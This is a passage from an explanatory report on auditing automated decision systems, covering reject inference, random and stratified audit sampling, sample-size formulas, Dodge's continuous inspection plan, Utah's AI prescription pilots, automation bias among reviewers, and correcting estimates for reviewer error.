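Lenders have long tried to fill the gap in their training data by guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The crudest version assumes that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. On Monedo's data, this was the worst of the ten approaches that Kozodoi and colleagues tried. A model trained only on accepted loans had an area under the curve of 0.798. Adding the rejected applicants as "bad" cut it to 0.668 and raised the bad-loan rate from 23.9% to 31.4%. An insurer risks the same problem if it trains a model on a database that marks rejected claims as invalid.

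The best approach, again the researchers' own, guesses far fewer labels:

1. It sets aside the rejected applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they add little.
2. A simple model scores a random selection of the rest.
3. The program labels only the applicants with the most extreme scores, and adds more bad cases than good ones.
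4. A stronger model trains on the enlarged data.
5. The cycle repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

This raised the area under the curve from 0.798 to 0.817 and lowered the bad-loan rate from 23.9% to 22.1%. The gain is modest, though several older methods reached only about 0.804. In the journal version, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) estimate that better training would add up to 2.07 percentage points to the return on each dollar lent, and better testing up to 5.76 points. For this lender, measuring the model's performance accurately mattered more than improving the model with guessed labels.

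Other evidence is less encouraging. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. It concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. Different assumptions about the 5,780 rejected applicants fit the bank's records equally well. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that over a cycle of retraining, reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall (the share of relevant cases it finds) collapses.

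De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human agreement instead. If experts would almost always screen out a certain kind of call, the program treats that decision as correct and trains on it. This is sensible where the experts are right, but staff who refused physiotherapy claims for years were also consistent, and the method would have trained the model to repeat their mistake. The researchers acknowledge this danger and leave shared biases to future work.

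### What can be bounded without new labels

If the insurer has no labels for its rejected claims and makes no assumptions about them, the share that were wrongly rejected could be anything from 0% to 100%. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) make the same point in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* about patients whom doctors never tested, since all or none of them could have the disease. To narrow the range, analysts need outside information or assumptions about the unlabeled cases.

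Knowing the overall rate helps in estimating the rate among untested cases. In a study of breast cancer among 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, Balachandar and colleagues had test results for about half. Of the women tested, 3% had a diagnosis. Public health statistics suggested a rate of about 2% for the whole population, which implies about 1% among the untested.

An insurer could try the same calculation. If it knew that 90,000 of its claims were valid and that it had paid 87,300 of them, it would know that it had wrongly rejected 2,700. But the result is very sensitive to the number of valid claims. If that number could be anywhere from 89,000 to 91,000, the share of rejections that were wrong could range from 14.5% to 31.6%. Cancer rates come from separate research, but an insurer has few ways to learn how many of its claims are valid without checking the ones it rejected.

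Analysts can also assume a limit on how different the hidden cases are. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, tried this with personal loans at a large Australian bank. If people without loans would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same recorded details, the mean squared error of a credit score was 0.143. If they could be up to twice as likely to default, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. That range is narrow enough to be useful if the assumed limit is correct.

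Mansouri puts a similar limit on the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Call the limit Γ (gamma). If a fraction *p* of the labelled cases of some kind default, the fraction among hidden cases of the same kind must lie between

*p* / (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

With *p* = 0.5 and Γ = 2, the range is one third to two thirds. Mansouri uses such ranges to calculate the smallest and largest possible values for a model's average error on its worst predictions. Every value in between is also possible, so only new labels or stronger assumptions can narrow that interval.

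A simulation in the same paper separates this kind of uncertainty from ordinary sampling error. As the number of cases rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the average width of the whole range fell from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part caused by missing labels stayed at 0.095.

The limit has to come from judgement, and a wrong choice can produce wrong results. Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid more than half of the outcomes, and set the true limit at 3. When he assumed a limit below 2, the estimated ranges never contained the right answer until he widened them for statistical error. When he assumed no difference, the analysis ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct limit, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided.

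For automated claims, it would be hard to find a believable limit on how much the odds of being valid differ between accepted and rejected claims. In the worked example, those odds are 87 to 1 among acceptances and 0.3 to 1 among rejections. The first is 291 times the second, and a fairly good system should produce a gap that large. A limit of 2 or 3 makes sense only for claims with nearly the same details that received different decisions, and a consistent system produces few such claims.

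In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask what analysts can conclude when the labelled cases could have been chosen in any way. They assume the best case for the current system, which is that it is right in every unlabelled case. If a new system still makes fewer errors for both of the groups they compare, and is no less fair, it is better whatever the missing labels are. The method needs some labelled cases of every kind, with both outcomes among them.

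This conclusion is strong, but it does little to help people whose claims were wrongly rejected. If the only labels come from claims that the current system accepted, the assumption treats all 11,700 rejections as correct. A new system could then gain credit for refusing bad payments but never for accepting claims that the old one rejected. Liu and colleagues can also calculate exact results, but only if labels are missing at random and there is overlap.

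### Appeals are a biased sample

When a claimant appeals, someone decides the rejected claim again, which supplies a label for it. But these labels can give a misleading estimate of the share of all rejections that were wrong. Suppose that 117 of the 11,700 rejected claimants in the worked example appeal, and 94 of them win. The insurer has then reversed 80% of the appealed rejections and 0.8% of all rejections. Neither figure is close to the true wrong-rejection share of 23.1%.

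The same appeal results fit almost any true share. If we assume for simplicity that every appeal reaches the right answer, each row of the table would produce 117 appeals and 94 wins.

| Wrong rejections | Wrong-rejection share | Wrongly rejected claimants who appeal | Correctly rejected claimants who appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.8% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| 2,700 | 23.1% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
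| 9,360 | 80% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The true share would be 0.8% only if every wrongly rejected claimant appealed, and 80% only if people with good and bad cases were equally likely to appeal. To choose between the rows, the insurer would need to know how many wrongly rejected people did not appeal, which is the number it was trying to find.

Real appeal figures are just as inconclusive. For the HealthCare.gov denials discussed earlier, KFF counts 262,982 appeals, or 0.3% of the denials, though the true number may be higher because the government withholds counts below ten. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, so even if every reversal corrected an error, appeals exposed errors in only about 0.1% of all denials.

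The success rate of 34% is also far below the 80.7% in Medicare Advantage. But the HealthCare.gov figures cover bills for care that patients have already received, while the Medicare figures cover requests for approval beforehand. The share of people who appeal is also very different, so we can't conclude from the gap that marketplace insurers decide more accurately.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. KFF originally reported that insurers upheld 56% of marketplace appeals in 2023. The rise to 66% could mean that insurers' decisions had improved, that more people with weak cases appealed, or that insurers became stricter about appeals. The 56% figure is itself uncertain, because Lo, Long and colleagues (2025) updated their analysis after the government corrected the 2023 data.

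People's knowledge of their rights also affects who appeals. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, including 34% of people with marketplace plans and 58% of those with Medicare. These outside reviews would give better labels than an insurer's review of its own decision, but they are rare. Marketplace consumers requested at least 5,881 in 2024, after about 4% of the internal appeals they had lost. KFF could not calculate how many succeeded because some counts were withheld.

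Reweighting can't correct the bias in labels from appeals either. People decide whether to appeal partly based on things the insurer never records, such as what their doctor told them, so the labels are missing not at random. Some kinds of claim may have no appeals at all, perhaps because the bills are too small to be worth the trouble, and then there are no labels for those claims to reweight.

Appeals are still worth studying because they correct individual errors, and a run of successful appeals about one treatment is a good reason to investigate it. But to estimate the wrong-rejection share, the insurer needs to control which rejections it reviews again. In a random audit, the program sets the chance of selection. If it gives every rejection some chance, there is overlap. Because that chance doesn't depend on what a claimant knows or a clerk suspects, the labels for the unselected claims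 are missing at random.

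## Choosing which decisions to audit and how many

To give every rejection a chance of selection, an audit program needs a list of all rejections, which statisticians call the sampling frame. A decision missing from the frame can't be sampled, so the audit result doesn't cover it.

### Listing the decisions

People can lose a claim without ever getting a rejection, so searching the database for claims marked "rejected" can miss some lost claims. In the worked example, that search finds 11,700 claims. Suppose another 1,300 claims that month never reached a decision, because software closed them over a missing document or the claimants withdrew them. If the insurer should have paid 650 of these, it wrongly turned away 3,350 of 13,000 claims, or 25.8%. An audit of only the claims marked "rejected" would still give an estimate near 23.1%.

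That gap is modest, but managers who are held responsible for the wrong-rejection share have a reason to widen it. If they have the software close 1,000 of the 2,700 wrongly rejected claims instead of rejecting them, the measured share falls to 1,700 / 10,700, or 15.9%, even though no claimant is better off.

The American unemployment audits show how an agency can build such a list. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state lists every denial it issued in a Sunday-to-Saturday week and draws its sample from that list. Staff also test whether the lists are complete. The audits leave out claims that the claimant withdrew. For the 2024 report, states drew 23,992 denials and removed 395 (1.6%) because the claimant had withdrawn the claim or the case should not have been on the list. So few removals can't change the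 national figure much. An insurer whose website invites people to withdraw whenever a document is missing could lose a far larger share of its sample.

A simple count catches many omissions. The number of claims that arrived in a month should equal the total of those accepted, rejected, closed, withdrawn and still waiting. If the two numbers differ, some claims are missing from the records.

Rejections that staff have since reversed should stay on the list too, because the system still got them wrong. The U.S. Department of Labor calculates its rate of improper denials both with and without the cases the agency had already corrected.

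The insurer also has to decide what each entry on the list represents. The unemployment programme lists weekly payments, so a person who draws benefits for 20 weeks has 20 chances of selection. That is right for estimating how many payments were wrong, but it would distort a description of the claimants unless analysts corrected for it. Similarly, a clinic that submits one bill three times and gets three rejections adds three entries to a list of decisions. An insurer that wants to know how many patients it wrongly refused would have to count those three rejections as one.

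### Selecting by chance, after the decision

Once the list is complete, a program can give each decision a new random number between 0 and 1 and select those whose number falls below the audit probability. With a probability of 0.03, it selects about 3% of them.

Auditors should select claims at random after the decisions are final and the files are locked. If staff know that auditors take every fiftieth claim, or every claim from the first Monday of the month, they can be more careful with those claims. Software can accidentally cause the same problem. If a claim's record already contains a mark for audit when the system decides it, the mark may affect which server handles the claim or how the model scores it. The audit would then measure only how the system treats marked claims.

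Operators can also bias a random sample by redrawing it. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number, called a seed, so a manager who disliked one sample could try other seeds until one gave a more favorable sample. To prevent this, someone outside the claims department can choose the seed after the list is closed and record it, so that anyone can rerun the draw and get the same cases.

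The program should store the audit probability with every decision on the list, selected or not, because insurers change these probabilities over time and nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. It should also store the number of decisions in each group, as the unemployment programme does every week, because analysts need those totals to turn sample results into estimates for the whole caseload.

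### How many cases to review

The formula for the margin of error in validation also applies to audits. Turned around, it gives the number of cases needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* (1 − *p*) / *m*²

If the insurer expects a wrong-rejection share of about 12% and wants to estimate it within 3 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.03², or 451 cases. The expected share can come from an earlier audit. Without one, the insurer can cautiously assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 1,068.

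Smaller samples can still be useful. In the unemployment programme, each state samples 150 denials a year from each of three types: those based on past earnings, those based on how the person left their job, and the rest. If 18 of the 150 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%, give or take 5 points. A state can tell from this that it has a serious problem, but not whether the error rate has fallen from 12% to 9%.

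In the worked example, reviewers re-checked 400 rejections. That sample gives a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points, so the insurer can estimate that between about 2,200 and 3,200 of the month's rejections were wrong. To halve the margin, it would need four times as many cases.

The size of the whole caseload matters surprisingly little. If *N* is the number of decisions on the list, the sample needed shrinks to

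*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) / *N*)

The insurer needs to audit 311 cases out of 1,000 rejections, 435 out of 11,700, and only 451 out of a million. A small insurer therefore has to audit a much larger fraction of its decisions than a big one to learn the same thing.

The insurer needs a sample of acceptances to estimate the valid-claim rejection rate, but that sample can be fairly small. If reviewers check 400 acceptances and find that about 1% were wrong, the number of valid claims among the acceptances is uncertain by about 900 in either direction, which changes the rate by only 0.03 percentage points. Uncertainty from the rejections sample matters much more, because it means the rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 3.5%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on rejections.

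### Rare errors and small groups

A margin of 3 points is too wide to be useful if the error rate is 1%. Keeping the margin at a quarter of the rate, as in the 12% example, requires a sample that grows quickly as errors become rarer.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3 points | 451 |
| 1% | 0.25 points | about 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.025 points | about 61,400 |

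The formula breaks down when reviewers find no errors at all, because it then gives a margin of zero, as if the system were certainly perfect. A better question is how high the error rate could be without making a clean sample surprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

95% upper limit = 3 / *n*

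By the rule of three, reviewers who find no errors in 300 cases can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%. One error in 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

If an error affects one decision in 1,000, reviewers need a sample of about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one such error. With 400 decisions, the chance is 33%.

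Small groups cause a similar difficulty, because the margin for a group depends on how many of its own cases are in the sample. An insurer that wants the share within 3 points for each of ten types of claim needs about 4,500 cases, not 451. The smallest groups, such as the 90 ventilator claims discussed earlier, barely appear in a random sample of all rejections. Even with the correction for short lists, the formula gives a sample of 76 for a list of 90 decisions, so the insurer may as well review them all.

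### Auditing some groups more heavily

Insurers can learn more from the same number of reviews by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. This guarantees that a small group gets enough cases, and it lets the insurer set a higher audit probability where it expects more errors. Varying the probability this way is often called risk-weighted sampling.

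Suppose the system was unsure about 1,700 of the 11,700 rejections. The insurer audits these at 20% and the other 10,000 at 3%.

| Group | Rejections | Audit probability | Cases audited | Found wrong | Each stands for | Estimated wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,700 | 20% | 340 | 170 | 5 | 850 |
| All others | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 54 | 33.3 | 1,800 |
| Total | 11,700 | | 640 | 224 | | 2,650 |

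Reviewers found 224 errors in 640 cases, or 35%. That rate is far too high for all rejections, because more than half of the sample came from the group with the highest error rate. To correct for this, analysts weight each case by one divided by its audit probability. An error in the first group counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 errors, and one in the second as 1 / 0.03 = 33.3. This gives an estimate of 2,650 errors in 11,700 rejections, or 22.6%, close to the true 23.1%.

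This is inverse-probability weighting, the same arithmetic as the lender's reweighting of its accepted loans. In symbols, if *q* is the audit probability of a case,

estimated wrong rejections = sum of 1 / *q* over the audited cases that were wrong

Heavier auditing of risky cases has a cost that is easy to overlook. For a stratified sample, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(sum over groups of *W*² *p* (1 − *p*) / *n*)

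where *W* is the group's share of all rejections. In this example the margin is 3.8 points. If the insurer had drawn its 640 cases evenly from the whole list, the margin would have been 3.2 points, but reviewers would have found only about 145 wrong rejections instead of 224. The risk-weighted design corrects more individual errors and supplies more examples for retraining, at the price of a less precise overall figure. An insurer should decide which of these it wants more before it sets the probabilities.

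Very low audit probabilities make the estimate unstable. At a probability of 0.1%, reviewers would check about 10 of the 10,000 ordinary rejections, and each error they found would add 1,000 to the estimate. One error more or less would move the overall share by 8.5 points. Large weights are a common problem, and *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) caps them when estimating the errors of a content-review system at Pinterest. A cap makes the estimate more stable but undercounts errors in the groups with the fewest audits.

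### Why no group can have a probability of zero

An audit that skips the rejections that look obvious can't give a reliable estimate of the overall share that were wrong. If the insurer in the example audited only its 1,700 low-confidence rejections, it would learn that about 850 of them were wrong but nothing about the other 10,000. The overall share could be anywhere from 7%, if the other 10,000 were all right, to 93%, if they were all wrong. Reweighting can't fix this, just as it can't for loan applicants whom a lender never funds.

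In this example, about two thirds of the wrong rejections are among those 10,000. A review of flagged cases misses these errors, which the AI made with high confidence.

Even a small audit removes most of the uncertainty. At a probability of 1%, reviewers would check about 100 of the 10,000. If 18 were wrong, the insurer could estimate the share of errors in that group at 18%, give or take 7.5 points. This estimate is rough, but without an audit the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

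Groups of claims are often left out of audits by accident. The audit team may have nobody who reads Vietnamese, or an old subsidiary's claims may sit in a separate database. The insurer can look for such gaps by listing the number of audits in the past year for every type of claim, language and region, and checking any that had none.

### Reducing the checks and bringing them back

When a system is new, its operator knows little about its error rate and has good reason to check everything. Later it may want to check less. In *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943), Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out a rule for goods coming off a production line:

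1. Inspectors check every item until they have seen a fixed number *i* in a row without a defect.
2. They then check only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen at random.
3. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking every item until they have again seen *i* good ones in a row.
4. They repair or replace every defective item they find.

The amount of checking therefore depends on the quality of the goods. If a fraction *p* of the items is defective, then over a long run inspectors check this fraction of them:

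*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

The share of defects that gets through is *p* (1 − *F*). The table applies the plan to automated decisions, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 5%.

| True error rate | Decisions reviewed, on average | Errors left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

The last column rises to about 1.5% and then falls, because a worse system is under full review more of the time. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. This limit holds over the long run if defects occur independently at a steady rate and inspectors recognise every defect they see.

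The plan can be slow to detect a sudden rise in errors. Suppose auditors check a random 5% of decisions, and the error rate of a system that has been running well jumps to 5%. On average, about 400 more decisions will go out before the sample includes a wrong one, and about 20 of those will be wrong.

The plan would almost certainly never reach step 2 for the rejections in the worked example. With 23.1% of them wrong, the chance of seeing 100 correct ones in a row is about four in a trillion. People would therefore keep reviewing every rejection, as they should when the system makes so many errors.

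An insurer can combine the plan with the weighted estimates. The audit probability is 1 during full review and 0.05 during sampling. It depends on earlier results, but it is fixed before each new selection, so the weights still work as long as the program records each probability. Anyone monitoring the figures has to allow for repeated testing, since a manager who looks every week will eventually see a bad week by chance.

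### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that reduces its checks in a similar way. An app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments to adults, without a visit to a doctor. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports the company's plan for reviewing these prescriptions.

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Review |
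|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case after the app has issued the prescription |
| 3 | All later patients | None given | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

Accounts of the third stage differ. Lund reports a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly review of a sample but gives no percentage. The percentage matters more than the timing because it determines how many cases physicians see.

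To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the app and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. These are all conditions for checking less. Dodge's plan also has a condition for checking more, where Utah's published plans are weaker. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand, the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Its review schedule has no rule for returning to full review if physicians find errors in the sample.

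The state can still step in. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. A return to full review would therefore depend on an official noticing a problem and deciding to act on it, a discretion Dodge's inspectors did not have.

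Utah has at least been slow to reduce the checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the refill pilot was still in its first phase when its five-month results came out. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That agreement rate is below the acne pilot's 95% target, although the tasks differ. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company rated none of the disagreements it reported in about the first three months as more than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

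A claims audit should copy the refill agreement's requirement that the company report how often physicians agree with the AI's denials, separately from its approvals. The acne plan, as Lund describes it, samples prescriptions in the third stage. A patient whom the app wrongly turns away has no prescription, so nobody would review that case unless the app had referred the patient to a doctor.

### Could the pilot reveal a rare error?

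The first stage is too small to test even the 95% target reliably. Suppose each of the 100 patients gets one prescription. If physicians would agree with the app 92% of the time in the long run, it would reach 95 out of 100 by luck in about 18% of such trials. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says agreement in earlier real cases was more than 96%. At exactly 96%, the app would miss the target about 21% of the time.

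The requirement of no serious adverse events is even weaker. The first two stages cover at most 600 patients. If none of them has a serious reaction, the upper limit on the reaction rate is 0.5% by the rule of three, or one patient in 200. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so the pilot would very likely pass even if the app made them several times more common.

An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 45% chance of occurring at all among 600 patients, so most errors this rare have to be found in the third stage. The chance of finding them there depends on the kind of error. If the app prescribes a cream that causes a rash, the patient may report it, and a physician will then review the case whether or not it is in the sample. Other errors produce no complaint. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a mark on the face that a dermatologist would want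 to examine for skin cancer, and the app overlooks it in the photographs. The patient has no side effect to report, so only the random sample can bring the case to a physician.

Physicians would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such patient. After the first 600, they would need to review 2,400 more, which at a 10% review rate would require another 24,000 prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the pilot twelve months, and the first two stages take at least twelve weeks. The app would have to issue about 600 prescriptions a week for the remaining 40 weeks. By the end, it would have overlooked the mark on about 24 patients in the third stage, and physicians would have reviewed two or three of them.

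## Establishing the right answer in each sampled case

A physician who reviews one of those acne patients could overlook the mark too. In the calculations so far, we have left out such mistakes and treated every reviewer's answer as correct. How many mistakes reviewers make depends on what they look at and what they already know about the system's decision.

### Re-reading the file or gathering new facts

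The cheapest way to label a rejected claim is to have a skilled reviewer reread the file and apply the rules. If that takes half an hour per claim, 400 rejections take 200 hours. The reviewer will catch many misread forms and misapplied rules, but not errors caused by information missing from the file. If the scanner dropped the second page of a referral letter, the reviewer has the same incomplete letter the system had and will probably reach the same wrong answer.

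An investigator can find such errors by gathering new facts, for example by phoning the claimant or asking the doctor for the whole letter. Staff in the American unemployment audits work this way. At four hours per claim, 400 claims would take 1,600 hours. Some facts will still be impossible to recover, and some claimants never answer. Analysts shouldn't drop the claimants who don't answer, because those who have moved or given up may have been wrongly rejected more often than the rest. The insurer also needs a lawful basis for requesting medical records, and it should pay any claim that turns out to be valid.

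New facts can show that a claimant was entitled to payment even though the system applied the rules correctly to the documents it had. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether the decision was correct given those documents and whether the claimant was entitled to the money. The first record helps engineers decide whether the model needs repair, and the second is needed to count the claimants who weren't paid what they were owed.

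An insurer can also combine the two methods. Reviewers re-read all 400 files, and investigators look into a random 100 of them to find out how many errors re-reading misses.

### Accepting some cases at random

Even an investigation can't establish whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it. To find out, the lender has to approve a random sample of the applicants its system would reject and wait to see whether they repay.

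Stripe, which processes card payments for businesses, has the same difficulty with fraud, because its models block suspicious payments before any cardholder can dispute them. Manapat points out in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk about Stripe's methods, that this also creates a problem for retraining, because each new model learns mostly from the kinds of fraud the old one missed. The remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments the model would have blocked. If 5% go through, each one counts as 20, as in a weighted audit.

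According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 are fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if it catches all the fraud, about half of the 2,000 payments it blocks are legitimate. Letting through a random 5% of those 2,000 would supply 100 labels, but about 50 of the payments let through would be fraudulent.

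Making some decisions at random can sacrifice fairly little value when little is at stake in each one. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the average value of a decision by about 0.5%, though the simulation did not measure the effect on cash collected. Approving loans at random is riskier, as Monedo's randomly approved loans showed, because the lender can lose the whole amount and the borrower can be left with a debt they can't repay. A large lender in Nigeria nevertheless approved some applicants it would normally have refused, in a trial of how digital loans affect borrowers' welfare.

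*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting the losses by having the lender set a lower bound and take chances only on applicants above it. The lender still learns nothing about applicants below the bound.

Random acceptance is easiest to defend when the company bears the loss itself and the loss is small. It is much harder to defend for a dangerous medicine or a threatening post, because the harm falls on people who never agreed to the experiment. It may also be unlawful. If the law requires a lender to check that borrowers can afford a loan, the lender can't skip the check for randomly chosen applicants, and a benefit agency usually has no power to pay people who don't qualify.

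Approving insurance claims at random usually wouldn't establish the right answer. Paying a physiotherapy bill, for example, doesn't reveal whether the policy covered it, so someone still has to investigate. Random selection is more useful for choosing which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It suggests making each claim's chance of investigation proportional to its predicted chance of fraud.

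### Hiding the system's verdict

Reviewers who know what an automated system decided tend to rely too much on that decision, a habit called automation bias. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers for it. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that was deliberately wrong. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had, then asked them all for their own mark.

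When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who believed it came from an AI system. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to the error. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

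A wrong rejection is a harsh error, so this result is a bad sign for audits of rejections. But every teacher in the experiment saw a mark first, so it measured the effect of the AI label and couldn't show how reviewers would judge without seeing a verdict. A field experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) comes closer, because its control group saw no recommendations. Volunteers screened 48 entries in a contest for health projects, and those who saw recommendations from GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than the control group. The advice clearly changed the verdicts, though the extra failures may have been deserved.

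Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Professional experience also doesn't reliably help people tell a bad system from a good one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals followed a discriminatory AI system's advice as often as a fair one's.

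Errors in applying rules may be the hardest to catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly found by an AI system, against tables in company reports. The participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules, the kind an audit of claims most needs to find. The participants were online workers, so specialist claims reviewers would probably do better.

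An audit should therefore remove the verdict, the confidence score and the rejection letter from each file. If the sample contains only rejections, the reviewers will still know what the system decided in every case. The insurer can solve this by mixing in the sampled acceptances, which it needs anyway to estimate the valid-claim rejection rate.

The design of the audit form can also affect how many errors reviewers report. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and this group marked fewer figures as wrong. Requiring a written explanation only from reviewers who would pay the claim could discourage them from finding wrong rejections. The form should require the same amount of work for either decision.

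Reviewers should label each case before seeing the system's reasons, and the program should keep that label even if they later change their minds. Showing them the reasons afterward can be useful because the system may have detected something they missed, such as a duplicate bill. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images and then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct a wrong answer 29 times and abandon a right one 38 times. When a reviewer changes a label, a second reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the system could settle the case.

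### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers who work separately can catch more errors than one. Suppose each catches 60% of wrong rejections and wrongly faults 2% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they catch 84% of the wrong rejections. They agree on 86% of all cases in the worked example, even though each misses 40% of the wrong rejections. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right, especially when most rejections are correct and easy to confirm.

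Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. Two people who read the same incomplete letter will miss the same fact. Beck and colleagues caution that agreement can overstate quality if all the reviewers saw the same AI suggestion. When most reviewers misunderstand a rule, adding more reviewers makes the result worse. If each has a 31% chance of catching an error, a majority vote of three will catch it only 23% of the time. A disputed case should go to someone who knows the rule better than the first two reviewers did.

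Sometimes a rule is too vague to settle whether a decision was right. A policy may cover treatment that is "medically necessary", and two competent doctors can apply those words differently to the same back injury. Gao and colleagues included "policy ambiguity" as a category when they classified the causes of missed posts at Pinterest. An audit needs a similar label for cases the rules don't settle. If reviewers find that 80 of 400 rejections were wrong and the rules don't settle another 24, the insurer should report a wrong-rejection share of 20% to 26%, before adding the usual margin of error.

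Whoever is responsible for the rule should then clarify it, and reviewers can apply the clarified version to later samples. For past claims, the law may determine the right answer. Courts in many countries interpret an unclear term in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and if that principle applies here, the 24 rejections were wrong.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers' mistakes don't usually cancel out. The reviewers in the last example catch 60% of wrong rejections, which is their sensitivity, and leave 98% of correct rejections standing, which is their specificity. If the true wrong-rejection share is 23.1%, one such reviewer working alone will report

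0.231 × 60% + 0.769 × 2% = 15.4%

The insurer would conclude that about 1,800 of its 11,700 rejections were wrong, when the real number was 2,700. If the insurer knows the reviewers' error rates, it can work backwards:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.154 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.134 / 0.58, or 23.1%. Medical researchers use the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

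The result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. Each row of this table starts from the same reported share of 15.4%.

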